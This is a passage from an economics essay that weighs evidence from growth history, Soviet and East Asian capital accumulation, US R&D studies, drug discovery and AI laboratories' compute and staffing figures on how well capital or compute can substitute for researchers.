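The stock of machines and buildings has grown much faster than the population over the past century, so economic history offers a rough test of the four views. It covers a far longer period than any laboratory's records.

If the number of researchers determines the pace of discovery, extra capital makes people richer without speeding up discovery, and progress slows once the research workforce grows more slowly. If capital determines the pace, an economy that keeps investing should keep finding ideas, and growth may accelerate even with a constant workforce. Economists who think people and capital limit each other expect extra capital to help at first, then less and less. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) gives the example of sending more and more laptops around the world, which would raise output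 until there was nobody left to use them. The view that compute can supply the researchers makes no separate prediction about the past, because earlier machines couldn't do a researcher's job.

Only the stronger versions of the capital view predict acceleration, so steady growth can be evidence against those versions but can't show which of the other views is right. Economies also use capital both to make goods and to help find ideas, and σ may differ between these uses.

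### The world since population growth slowed

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) applies Kremer's idea of accelerating growth to estimates of total world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Its model lets the growth rate depend on the size of the economy and adds random shocks, so a plague or a war affects all later output. The model fits most of history well, but it implies that output will become infinite around 2047, give or take 16 years.

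Recent growth has been slower than that. Roodman repeatedly fitted the model to the data up to a given date and predicted the next observation. The last four observations, all since 1990, were low relative to the model's predictions. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and fell by half over the next five decades. Output growth fell less, partly because China and other poor countries were catching up.

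Davidson attributes the end of acceleration to the demographic transition. From about 1880, people in developed countries had fewer children as they got richer. Extra output still led to more capital and better technology, but no longer to more people. Output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. If capital kept pace with output, capital per person has more than tripled since 1960.

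Slower population growth isn't enough to stop acceleration, though. Roodman illustrates the feedback with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and invests in all four. Output quadruples in the first generation and rises ninefold in the second. If population is instead fixed, skills play no part and capital has a weight of 0.4 in production, output still rises 2.6-fold in the first generation and 3.2-fold in the second. Growth keeps accelerating because the example assumes that a unit of investment always produces the same amount of new technology. It stops accelerating only if ideas also get harder to find.

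Davidson calculates how much harder ideas must become to find for growth to stay steady. He measures ideas by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If research draws on the economy's output, as in Roodman's model, and capital has a weight of 0.4, then φ must be below about −0.67. Roodman's method gives a φ of 0.2 using data since 10,000 BC and −1.3 using data since AD 1000. Growth has not accelerated for more than a century, which Davidson considers strong evidence against values as high as 0.2 in modern economies.

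Acceleration may also have ended because ideas suddenly got much harder to find. Jones once estimated a φ of 0.5 from the past 10,000 years, whereas the figures that Bloom and colleagues collected for the modern US economy imply about −2. Davidson doubts that this change was the main cause. In the models he examines, growth accelerates only if population responds to output, whichever of the two values φ takes. But some of those models leave capital out of research. If capital has a weight of 0.4 in research too, with σ and λ both equal to 1, a φ of 0.5 would produce acceleration without any contribution from population. In that case, growth could have become steady only if ideas got harder to find.

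Critics doubt that the early data show a feedback loop. Most people lived close to subsistence before 1800, so economists estimate early output largely from population. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BC is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each. These estimates can't show what capital contributed, and they may be too rough to distinguish gradual acceleration from a few separate jumps, such as those after the adoption of farming and industry. If growth jumped for unrelated reasons, we can learn much less about capital from the slowdown in population growth.

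Roodman's own results partly support the critics. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of his model's predictions, which suggests the nineteenth century broke with the earlier pattern. Davidson found that models of this kind still predict explosive growth by 2100 if he drops the data before 1300, but not if he drops the data before 1600. Defenders reply that the critics mainly reject one exact version of the theory, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to output, and that a weaker relationship would still produce acceleration. The steady growth since 1900 is much better documented and is more useful evidence about capital.

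### Researchers outgrew population too

Population is a poor proxy for the number of researchers. In his 1995 paper, Jones cited National Science Foundation figures showing that the number of US scientists and engineers in R&D rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987. That is about 4.4% a year, while the US population grew by about 1.3% a year. In a 2002 paper, Jones attributed most US economic growth since 1950 to better education and a rising share of people doing research, and only a small part to population growth. Neither education nor the share of people doing research can rise forever, so his account implies that growth will eventually slow.

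Capital may not have outgrown researchers in this period. If output per person grew by 2% a year and population by 1.3%, total output grew by about 3.3%. Capital that kept pace with output therefore grew more slowly than the research workforce.

This makes it very hard to learn σ from the American record. Combined research effort would have grown by 3.3% to 4.4% a year whatever the value of σ. Growth of 2% in output per person corresponds to TFP growth of about 1.2% if capital's weight in production is 0.4. If λ = 1, these figures imply a φ between about −1.8 and −2.7, and Davidson gives −2.1 as the estimate from Bloom and colleagues. Using population growth to measure research effort would give a φ of about −0.1 and greatly underestimate how quickly ideas get harder to find.

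Comparing capital with ordinary workers doesn't help much either. *CES and Related Production Functions* reproduces a calculation by the economist Richard Nelson for 1947 to 1960, when the US capital stock grew about 3% a year faster than the labour force. Setting σ to 0.5 rather than 1 lowers predicted growth by only about 0.01 percentage points in a single year. The effect grows as capital pulls further ahead, but it still averages only about 0.12 points a year over the 13 years, which an ordinary recession could hide. Nelson also concluded that extra capital per worker explained only a small fraction of postwar productivity growth, whatever the value of σ.

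### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union accumulated capital much faster, so a low σ should be easier to see there. Popov (2006), in *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy*, reports that Soviet output per worker grew by 3% a year in the 1930s and 6% in the 1950s. TFP growth rose from 0.6% to 2.8% between those decades, then fell in every later decade and became negative in the 1980s. Subtracting TFP growth from growth in output per worker gives the contribution of extra capital per worker, which was 3.2 percentage points a year in the 1950s. If capital had a weight of 0.4, this implies that capital per worker grew by about 8% a year.

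One explanation for the later slowdown is that capital became plentiful relative to workers and was a poor substitute for them. Weitzman (1970) first proposed this in *Soviet postwar economic growth and capital labor substitution*. In *The Soviet Economic Decline*, Easterly and Fischer (1995) found that Soviet growth between 1960 and 1989 was the worst in the world after allowing for investment and education. They could account for the slowdown since 1950 with constant TFP growth and a falling marginal product of capital (the extra output from one more unit of capital). The Soviet capital-to-output ratio rose no more than Japan's or South Korea's, and they concluded that the Soviet Union suffered more from accumulation because its σ was unusually low.

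Popov's figures show TFP growth collapsing, while Easterly and Fischer's account keeps it constant. Both can describe the same history. Suppose capital per worker grows by 6% a year, better technology adds a constant 1.5 percentage points to growth, the true σ is 0.5, and capital and labour start with equal weights.

| Year | Capital per worker | Capital's contribution to growth | Growth in output per worker | TFP growth if an economist assumes σ = 1 |
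|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 3.0 points | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 3.2× | 1.4 points | 2.9% | −0.1% |
| 40 | 10× | 0.5 points | 2.0% | −1.0% |

An economist who assumes σ = 1, as the Cobb-Douglas form does, keeps crediting capital with 3 points a year, so technology seems to get worse. Popov notes that several studies using this form blamed weak and falling technical progress.

In a market economy, a falling capital share of income would point to a low σ, but the Soviet economy lacked market prices. *Production Functions Estimates for Soviet Industry and Some Implications* therefore estimates σ by comparing output with the quantities of labour and capital. Both explanations in the example fit these data.

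The statistical evidence has other weaknesses. *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited* (Beare, 2008) found an error in Easterly and Fischer's work and reported that correcting it changed the results substantially. *Reply to Brendan Beare* (Easterly and Fischer, 2008) accepted the criticism but said that a modified version of the model still gave a low σ. *Capital-Labour Substitution and Slowdown in Soviet Economic Growth* (Bairam, 1990) let σ vary over time and found that it was below 1 and falling quite rapidly. The studies mostly agree that σ was low, but their exact figures deserve little confidence.

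Central planning may itself have made capital less useful. *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?* (Saul, 2017) reviews the debate and lists falling productivity, rigid planning and "soft budgets" among the rival explanations. A firm with a soft budget can expect the state to cover its losses, so it has little reason to use machines well.

Weitzman (1979), in *Technology Transfer to the USSR*, later tested whether machinery imported from the West was more productive in Soviet industry than other capital, and found no significant difference for 1960–75. If the main problem had been outdated Soviet machines, the imports should have done better. The result is compatible with a shortage of workers to operate the machines, but also with a system that wasted machinery regardless of its quality.

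Easterly and Fischer found some evidence that military spending contributed modestly to the decline. According to an account quoted on the blog Nintil, they also found that Soviet research for civilian production increased substantially between 1959 and 1984. The slowdown therefore happened despite more civilian research, perhaps because ideas were getting harder to find or because Soviet firms had little incentive to use them.

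The Soviet record is reasonable evidence that capital can be a poor substitute for labour in making goods, at least under central planning. It is much weaker evidence about research, because the estimates of σ compare a country's whole capital stock with its whole workforce. A shortage of workers in steel mills, for example, is little evidence about whether scientists could use more equipment.

### East Asia

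Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also accumulated capital rapidly, but their fast growth lasted longer. Popov likens Japan from the 1950s to the 1970s, and South Korea and Taiwan from the 1960s to the 1980s, to the Soviet Union in the 1950s. In all four economies, output per unit of capital fell, but output per worker rose fast enough for TFP to increase markedly.

Economists disagree about how much of East Asia's growth came from productivity. Alwyn Young argued in *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995) that most of it came from investment, education and a larger share of people in work, and that productivity growth in the region was not exceptional. Chang-Tai Hsieh objected in 2002 that if investment in Singapore had been as high as the national accounts showed, returns on capital should have fallen, but they had not. He estimated that Singapore's productivity grew considerably faster than Young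 had found.

Neither Young's account nor Hsieh's shows whether capital can replace researchers at the frontier, which is the question that matters for algorithmic progress. If Young was right, a country can grow quickly for decades by adding capital and skills, without finding many new ideas. Even if Hsieh was right, the productivity gains could have come mostly from adopting technology that other countries had invented. Catching up also seems to have limits. Davidson notes that even China, at its fastest, never sustained growth above 10% a year.

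Comparing East Asia with the Soviet Union suggests that σ depends on how people organise production. The capital-to-output ratio rose in both, but East Asian economies made better use of the extra capital. An estimate of σ from one economy may therefore apply poorly to another, and even more poorly to an AI laboratory.

### What steady growth rules out

Whether growth accelerates depends on how much capital contributes to both production and research. In the notation used so far, with σ = 1 throughout, Davidson's condition for acceleration is

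φ + λβ/(1 − α) > 1

where α is capital's weight in making goods and β is its weight in research. Earlier the threshold was φ + λβ = 1. The extra term 1 − α appears because ideas here are measured by TFP. When α is 0.4, a 1% rise in TFP eventually raises output by about 1.67%, since the extra output also pays for more capital.

The table shows how high φ must be for growth to accelerate when the research workforce grows steadily, α is 0.4, and σ is 1 in goods production.

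| Capital's role in research | φ needed if λ = 1 | φ needed if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None, or σ below 1 | 1 | 1 |
| σ = 1, β = 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| σ = 1, β = 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| σ above 1 | −0.67 | 0.17 |

Since growth in the leading economies has not accelerated, values of φ above these thresholds are unlikely for research as a whole. For example, φ is unlikely to be 0.5 if λ = 1, σ = 1 and capital's weight in research is 0.4. If capital is a good substitute for researchers and λ = 1, even a φ of zero is hard to reconcile with the lack of acceleration.

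But if φ is about −2, as the postwar US figures suggest, growth stays steady in every row of the table, so the record is compatible with σ above, below or equal to 1 in research. We can't conclude that researchers are irreplaceable just because growth didn't accelerate as capital increased. Ideas may have become harder to find too quickly for the extra capital to speed up growth.

The record is more informative about σ in goods production. Davidson shows that if labour and capital together have constant returns, σ is above 1, and technology keeps improving, growth eventually accelerates whatever the value of φ. Steady growth is therefore evidence against a σ well above 1 in past production, though a σ only slightly above 1 might not have had a visible effect yet.

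These limits on φ describe economy-wide research, and particular fields may be very different. Davidson cites a φ of 0.85 for machine-learning software, close to the 0.8 for Moore's Law. Values this high could produce acceleration if algorithmic progress funded more compute as strongly as productivity growth funds more capital. That can't be tested with national growth figures, because AI was too small a part of the economy for most of the period. Measured capital also grew partly because of new ideas, so the figures don't isolate the effect of adding capital.

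History does little to rule out machines that can do research. Davidson calculates that if σ rose above 1 in both research and the production of goods, growth would accelerate even with a φ of −2 and some limit from land or natural resources. No economy has yet met that condition, so the steady growth of the past century doesn't show what would happen if one did.

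## Research sectors in which equipment outgrew staff

National growth figures combine research with all other uses of capital in an economy, but two recent studies look at research alone. Both find that inputs other than labor have grown faster than the research workforce, and that capital and researchers are complements. However, the first study's measure of capital consists largely of earlier researchers' pay.

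### American research from 1968 to 2019

In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) measured the output of US research by patent applications. They used a monthly labour survey to count researchers across a broad set of occupations, from physicists and programmers to dentists. For capital, they added up official figures for R&D investment and assumed that the stock loses 15% of its value every year.

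| US research, 1968–2019 | Average growth a year |
|---|---|
| Patent applications | 3.2% |
| R&D capital | 3.4% |
| R&D labour | 2.1% |
| Researchers' real pay | 0.8% |
| Real R&D spending | 3.3% |

These growth rates alone can't reveal σ. Patents may have risen because researchers had more capital, or because they made better use of what they had. Growiec and colleagues therefore fitted two equations together. One is the idea production function, with a separate productivity term for each input. The other describes how a cost-minimising laboratory divides its budget. Apart from a constant, it is

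ln(rK / wL) = ((σ − 1)/σ) · ln(E_K·K / E_L·L)

The left side compares spending on capital with spending on researchers. Researchers' pay is w, and r is the yearly cost of using a unit of capital, which Growiec and colleagues set to the real interest rate plus depreciation. E_K and E_L are the productivity of capital and labour, so the right side compares effective capital with effective labour. If σ is 0.75, then (σ − 1)/σ is −1/3, and a 10% rise in effective capital relative to effective labour lowers spending on capital relative to researchers by about 3%. If σ is above 1, relative spending on capital rises instead.

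Nobody observes E_K or E_L. Economists have known for decades that they can't identify both σ and the path of each input's productivity from such data without some assumption about those paths. Growiec and colleagues tried several assumptions. Their simpler versions put σ anywhere from 0.74 to 2.53. The two versions they prefer, which fit the data much better, let researchers' productivity grow steadily while capital's productivity moves in long waves. These estimate σ at 0.79 and 0.76, and statistical tests reject a value of 1.

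In the preferred versions, researchers' productivity rises by 1.1% a year, so effective labour grows by about 3.2% a year. Capital's productivity falls until the early 1980s, rises while laboratories adopt computers and the internet, and then stalls. Over the whole period, effective capital grows more slowly than effective labour. Since the scarcer of two complements limits output, Growiec and colleagues conclude that American research was short of capital. They find no lasting fall in the combined productivity of the two inputs, and suggest that ideas have mainly come to need more sophisticated equipment rather than become harder to find. They advise governments to support investment in such equipment, and not necessarily more hiring.

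The shortage is an inference from the model, since the measured capital stock grew faster than the workforce. By themselves, the growth rates in the table suggest that capital is a good substitute for researchers. If r had no trend, spending on capital rose by about 0.4% a year relative to spending on researchers, while capital per researcher rose by 1.3%. An input usually has to be a good substitute to take a growing share of the budget as it becomes more plentiful. Without the productivity terms, the budget equation would give a σ of about 1.5.

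The estimate falls below 1 because capital became less productive relative to labour in the model. This could reflect worse equipment, but a term flexible enough to follow long waves will also pick up other influences on patenting. For example, Growiec and colleagues note that firms may have become more willing to patent their inventions.

### Other measures of ideas

Growiec and colleagues checked their result by replacing patent applications with two other measures of output. One was growth in total factor productivity, adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. The other was the number of highly cited patents, available up to 2009. They also tried different counts of researchers and left out publicly funded capital.

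| Output | Inputs | σ when capital's productivity can move in waves |
|---|---|---|
| Patent applications | Main measures | 0.76–0.79 |
| Patent applications | Other counts of researchers | 0.64–0.84 |
| Patent applications | Private R&D capital only | 0.79–0.82 |
| Total factor productivity growth | Main measures | 0.60–0.61 |
| Highly cited patents | Main measures | 0.75–0.84 |

The estimates stay below 1, although one of the three for highly cited patents is too imprecise to rule out 1. The claim that ideas are no harder to find is less robust. When output is measured by productivity growth instead of patents, researchers' own productivity falls by 2.5% a year, as Bloom and colleagues would expect. Growiec and colleagues reply that this version measures percentage growth, and that obstacles elsewhere in the economy may stop firms from adopting new technology. Both replies are reasonable,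 but the claim still depends on counting patents.

All of these checks also build capital from the same kind of investment data, so they can't reveal a problem with those data.

### What the capital stock contains

Growiec and colleagues give the Very Large Telescope and researchers' computers as examples of R&D capital. They justify the 15% depreciation rate partly by the large share of fast-ageing equipment in research. Their investment figures come from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, and include researchers' salaries.

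Since 2013, the U.S. national accounts have treated research as an investment because firms can use its results for years, as they use a machine. Most firms do research for themselves, so it has no market price. BEA therefore values it at what it cost to produce, whether or not it succeeded, and classifies it as intellectual property, alongside software and artistic works. BEA's *The Evolving Treatment of R&D in the U.S. National Economic Accounts* (2020) lists equipment and buildings as separate categories in its investment table. R&D investment measures total spending on R&D (Guci, van Duym and colleagues, *Preliminary Results From a New R&D Satellite Account*, 2024).

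Most of that spending goes on people. The US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) breaks down business research costs in *Domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*. Pay, benefits, share awards and temporary staff made up 68% of the $692 billion total in 2022, while equipment bought that year and depreciation came to about 5%. Some of the remainder, such as leases, may also pay for equipment, but much of it goes on materials and services. For the whole economy, *Concepts, Data, and Methods for Preparing Experimental National and State-Level R&D Production Statistics* (Guci, Medeiros and van Duym, 2025) puts R&D investment at $1,003 billion in 2023. Its measure of value added by research excludes roughly $300 billion of this, mostly because that money paid for energy, materials and outside services.

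The "capital" in the study is therefore mainly the accumulated cost of earlier research, and about two-thirds of business research costs are for labour. With 15% depreciation and 3.4% growth, the latest five years of spending make up about 62% of the stock. The model's comparison of capital with labour is thus largely a comparison of the last few years' payrolls with today's staff.

This can make capital appear to outgrow researchers even if laboratories buy no equipment. If research costs consisted only of pay, and the number of researchers grew by 2.1% a year and their real pay by 0.8%, spending would grow by about 2.9% a year. The capital stock built from that spending would eventually grow at the same rate. Rising pay would then explain nearly two-thirds of the gap between capital and labour growth. The exact share depends on how well BEA's price index for research removes pay rises,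 but the 3.4% growth in capital can't be read as growth in equipment.

The figures also leave out software research, an area close to AI. *Measuring R&D in the National Economic Accounting System* (Crawford, Lee and colleagues, 2014) explains that BEA counts this research as software investment and removes it from R&D to avoid counting it twice. Software research grew from 2–3% of US business R&D in 1990 to about 20% in 2012. Growiec and colleagues include programmers in their labour figures, so they count many of the people who do this research but not the investment it represents. This tends to make capital look scarcer than it was.

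A σ of 0.7 to 0.8 from these data mostly measures how well new researchers can make up for a lack of recent research. Poor substitution would be unsurprising, since scientists need earlier results to build on. In the idea production function, however, φ is meant to capture the effect of past ideas. The study may have found that people and knowledge really are complements, but it provides little evidence on whether extra chips can replace people.

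### Inputs other than labour

In *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth* (2024), a US Census Bureau working paper, Lorenz Ekerdt separates the research workforce from all non-labour inputs. He finds that these inputs are significant and have grown much faster than the workforce. In his growth accounts, he attributes at least 77% of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s to these inputs.

That is strong evidence that a model with researchers as the only input misdescribes how research is done, but weaker evidence that buying more inputs could have sustained growth without more people. Ekerdt shows that a standard semi-endogenous model would produce a similar split on its balanced growth path, and he argues from this that the 77% isn't just a by-product of the economy devoting a rising share of its resources to research. But in such a model, as in the earlier growth-accounting example,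 capital can account for most of the growth even though all growth depends on a growing headcount.

The formula for capital that grows with output gives almost exactly Ekerdt's figure if λ = 1, φ = 0.35 and capital's weight in research is 0.4. For each 1% increase in headcount, ideas then grow by 4% and capital by 5%. Capital adds 0.4 × 5 = 2 percentage points to the growth of research effort and people add 0.6, so capital accounts for 77% of that growth.

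Ekerdt also estimates σ, and his results suggest that labour and non-labour inputs are complements. Combined with the difference in their growth rates, this implies that idea growth slows. When σ is below 1, the faster-growing input's share of costs shrinks, so the growth rate of research effort falls towards that of the slower-growing input. Suppose non-labour inputs grow by 5% a year and the workforce by 2%, each starting at half of costs. Research effort at first grows by 3.5% a year. If σ is 0.5, non-labour inputs fall to about 19% of costs after fifty years, and effort then grows by only 2.6% a year.

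As with the Soviet figures, an economist who assumed a σ of 1 could misread this slowdown, in this case as a sign that ideas are getting harder to find. Ekerdt argues that the workforce has lagged behind, whereas Growiec and colleagues think research has had too little effective capital for its researchers. Both agree that the inputs are complements. They disagree about which one has been scarce largely because only Growiec and colleagues find that capital's productivity lagged so far behind.

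### Drug discovery

Drug discovery equipment has improved greatly. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues, 2012) reports that new chemical methods raised the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make each year by perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster after the 1970s, and the cost of screening a collection of compounds against a protein fell about tenfold from the mid-1990s. Yet the number of new drugs approved per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of R&D halved roughly every nine years from 1950, falling 80-fold in total. People in the industry call this trend Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law).

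Part of the explanation is that better equipment sped up only some steps. A company still has to test a promising compound in patients, and sequencing machines don't make a disease progress faster. If the work before clinical trials made up a third of the cost of a new drug, eliminating that cost would raise the number of drugs per dollar by only half. This bottleneck explains why cheaper screening helped so little, but it doesn't explain an 80-fold decline, because cheaper screening shouldn't make the other steps more expensive.

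Regulation could do that. After the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects, a 1962 US law required companies to prove that new drugs worked. Scannell and colleagues argue that regulators tighten their standards after each failure and seldom relax them. They also blame companies' habit of spending more in the hope of beating rivals, and competition from older drugs, since a new treatment has to improve on cheap ones that already work. But regulation can't be the only cause, because many candidates fail in trials when they don't help patients, and stricter rules only expose those failures.

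Another explanation, more relevant to AI, is that tests poorly predict how a drug will work in people. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) models drug discovery as a search for rare successes using imperfect tests. In the model, lowering the correlation between a test and the outcome in patients by 0.1 can cancel the benefit of screening ten or even a hundred times as many compounds. Companies may have moved from slow but informative experiments on animals and tissues to fast ones on isolated proteins, and lost more in accuracy than they gained in volume.

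The later evidence fits this account fairly well. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020) found that productivity stopped declining around 2010 and then recovered somewhat. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel and colleagues, 2024) found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in development if human genetic evidence linked their target to the disease. Cheap sequencing seems to have been most useful where it helped scientists choose what to test. The evidence doesn't show how much each cause contributed to the earlier decline, so it would be rash to estimate σ from the 80-fold fall.

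Drug research also shows why spending is a poor measure of capital. According to Crawford and colleagues, US drug manufacturers invested about $57 billion in R&D in 2009. The national accounts count failed compounds at full cost, so as each successful drug requires more spending on failures, the industry appears to accumulate more research capital, and that capital appears to become less productive.

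### From laboratory equipment to chips

Compute is much more general than a sequencing machine because the same chips are used at every stage, from the first test to the finished model. An AI laboratory can measure its results in hours or weeks, without waiting for patients to recover. Cheap compute is therefore less likely than cheap screening to speed up one step and leave the rest unchanged. Approval rules also have little effect on algorithmic progress, because developers don't need a regulator's permission to test a new method.

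Poorly predictive tests are also a danger in AI research. Researchers who use small models to choose methods for large ones rely on a proxy, much as a chemist relies on an isolated protein. A laboratory that runs ten times as many small experiments may gain little if their results are slightly less reliable.

Both estimates of σ also come from decades in which equipment could rarely do a researcher's work, so at best they apply to experimental compute, not inference compute. The US data of Growiec and colleagues do not cover the changes that AI forecasters care about, because even on their generous measure, capital per researcher only about doubled in half a century. If an AI laboratory's compute grew 3.3-fold a year while its headcount stayed fixed, its compute per researcher would double in about seven months.

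## What AI laboratories' spending and staffing show

Compute per employee at a leading AI laboratory can double in about a year, which is a large enough change for σ to matter. But laboratories mostly report total spending and staff, while σ depends on the experiments and researchers that produce better algorithms.

### Growth in compute, staff and pay

Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026, when it filed a prospectus for a stock-market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from the filing how the company divides its compute between customers and its own work. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* gives the cost of paying staff in shares.

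| Anthropic's spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8× |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3× |
| Training, research and internal use (at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9× |
| Stock-based pay | $0.29 billion | $2.2 billion | 7.7× |

According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compute spending has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. The amount of compute has probably grown faster than spending, because each operation has become cheaper. If the price of compute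 halves every two years, a laboratory that quadruples its spending in a year gets about 5.7 times the compute.

Staff numbers are less certain. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives Anthropic's revenue per employee as $6.6 million over the latest 12 months, up from $1.4 million the year before. Dividing the revenue figures in that article and in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* by these amounts implies about 5,300 employees on average in the later year and at least 1,800 in the earlier one, so Anthropic's staff grew about threefold at most. News reports since 2023 have put OpenAI's headcount at about half of what market-research firms report. Based on the news reports' figures, its staff has been growing about 1.7-fold a year.

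Pay is even harder to measure, because much of it comes as shares. Anthropic expects to record $26.8 billion in costs over the coming years for share awards it has already granted. If it had listed on 30 June, it would have had to record a further $2.9 billion at once, about half of what it spent on compute for training, research and internal use in the previous six months. These figures also cover every employee, including sales staff and lawyers.

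### Why a rising compute share suggests that σ is above 1

When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, σ determines whether a cost-minimising laboratory spends a larger or smaller share of its budget on it. If r is the price of compute and w is a researcher's pay, the constant-elasticity function gives

rK / wL = [β/(1−β)]^σ · (w/r)^(σ−1)

The table shows what happens when compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers.

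| σ | Compute per researcher | Spending on compute relative to spending on researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times higher | about a third as high |
| 1 | 10 times higher | unchanged |
| 2 | 100 times higher | 10 times higher |

If σ is below 1, the laboratory should spend a growing share of its budget on people, because they have become the bottleneck. If it spends a growing share on compute instead, the simplest explanation is that σ is above 1.

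The long-run history of the field seems to fit that explanation. On the earlier rough estimate, compute per researcher rose at least 10,000-fold in the 13 years after AlexNet. If σ had been 0.7 throughout, spending on compute relative to researchers would have fallen to about a fiftieth of its 2012 level. The Information reported that OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024. Given that ratio, a σ of 0.7 implies that laboratories spent nearly 99% of their research budgets on compute in 2012, which is implausible because the best-known model that year ran on two gaming graphics cards. A σ of 2 implies a share of about 1.4%.

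Compute is now the largest cost at the companies for which figures exist. It made up 57% to 70% of 2025 spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Epoch AI figures reproduced in Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026). However, these are shares of all spending, and Epoch AI couldn't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other costs.

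Compute's share of a research budget depends on what counts as research compute, even for a single company and year. By The Information's figures, compute took 59% of OpenAI's 2024 research budget. Epoch AI's much higher estimate of experimental compute, about $4.5 billion, would raise that share to 87%. The difference matters for forecasts because the ceiling on research effort depends on budget shares as well as on σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. If σ is 0.75, unlimited researchers would multiply effort by 4.9 with a 59% compute share, but by only 1.5 with an 87% share.

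A rising compute share can also mislead because factors unrelated to σ affect it. Laboratories buy chips to train bigger models and serve customers, and they may stockpile them for when AI systems can do research. Anthropic says it has always had more demand than compute, and it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so this year's spending partly reflects last year's expectations. Some compute comes from investors such as Amazon, possibly not at market prices.

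AI laboratories now also spend part of their compute budgets on labour done by AI systems. In September 2026, Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase. If a laboratory hires fewer engineers and runs more coding agents, compute's share of its spending rises because AI systems can do engineers' work. That rise is not evidence about whether experiments can replace researchers.

The most serious complication is that, as noted earlier, only near-frontier experiments may be informative. A laboratory might then spend more on compute each year just to run the same number of them. In that case, a rising compute share would indicate a bottleneck, and σ could be well below 1.

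### A regression on four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between 2014 and 2024. They started from the assumption that a laboratory chooses the cheapest combination of research compute K and human researchers H for whatever research effort it wants. At that combination, an extra dollar spent on either input adds the same amount of effort. Taking logarithms of this condition gives

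ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + σ · ln(β/(1−β))

The last term is a constant, so σ is the slope of a line that relates compute per researcher to relative prices. Whitfill and Wu gave each laboratory its own constant, so they mostly compared each laboratory with itself over time. They assumed that AI systems did no research labour before 2025.

They had 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year, and they had to estimate much of the data:

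- For headcount, they used figures from the data provider PitchBook, which don't separate researchers from other staff.
- For pay, they had financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. They filled the gaps with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.
- For the price of compute, they used cloud rental rates, matched to the chips each laboratory was probably using.
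- For training compute, they added up Epoch AI's estimates for the models a laboratory released in a year. If it released no major model, they repeated the previous year's figure.
- For research compute, they took one third of training compute, for every laboratory in every year. The ratio comes from The Information's report on OpenAI's spending in 2024.

This regression gives a σ of 2.58, so a 1% rise in researchers' pay relative to the price of compute goes with 2.58% more compute per employee. In a second version, the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, instead of its total compute. This number is

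E = x · K / T

where T is the compute used to train released models, and x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If runs a thousandth of the frontier size are just as informative, x is 1,000. The estimating equation gains one more term:

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + (1−σ) · ln T + constant

The estimate of σ is now −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers would achieve nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

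Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different samples and methods. The numbers in brackets are standard errors.

| Sample or method | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
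| Using local wages to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| Compute price adjusted for better algorithms | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

The standard errors for the main results roughly double, to 0.66 and 0.42, when Whitfill and Wu allow for their uncertainty about the data. The estimate for 2020 onwards, the years most like the present, is too imprecise to rule out a σ of 1. The fifth row uses regional wages to address the possibility that something else, such as more productive researchers, raised both pay and compute use. Wages in a laboratory's region affect what it has to pay but shouldn't otherwise affect how it does research.

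### Why the two estimates diverge

Both versions use the same laboratories and the same spending. They differ on whether the non-human input became cheaper or dearer.

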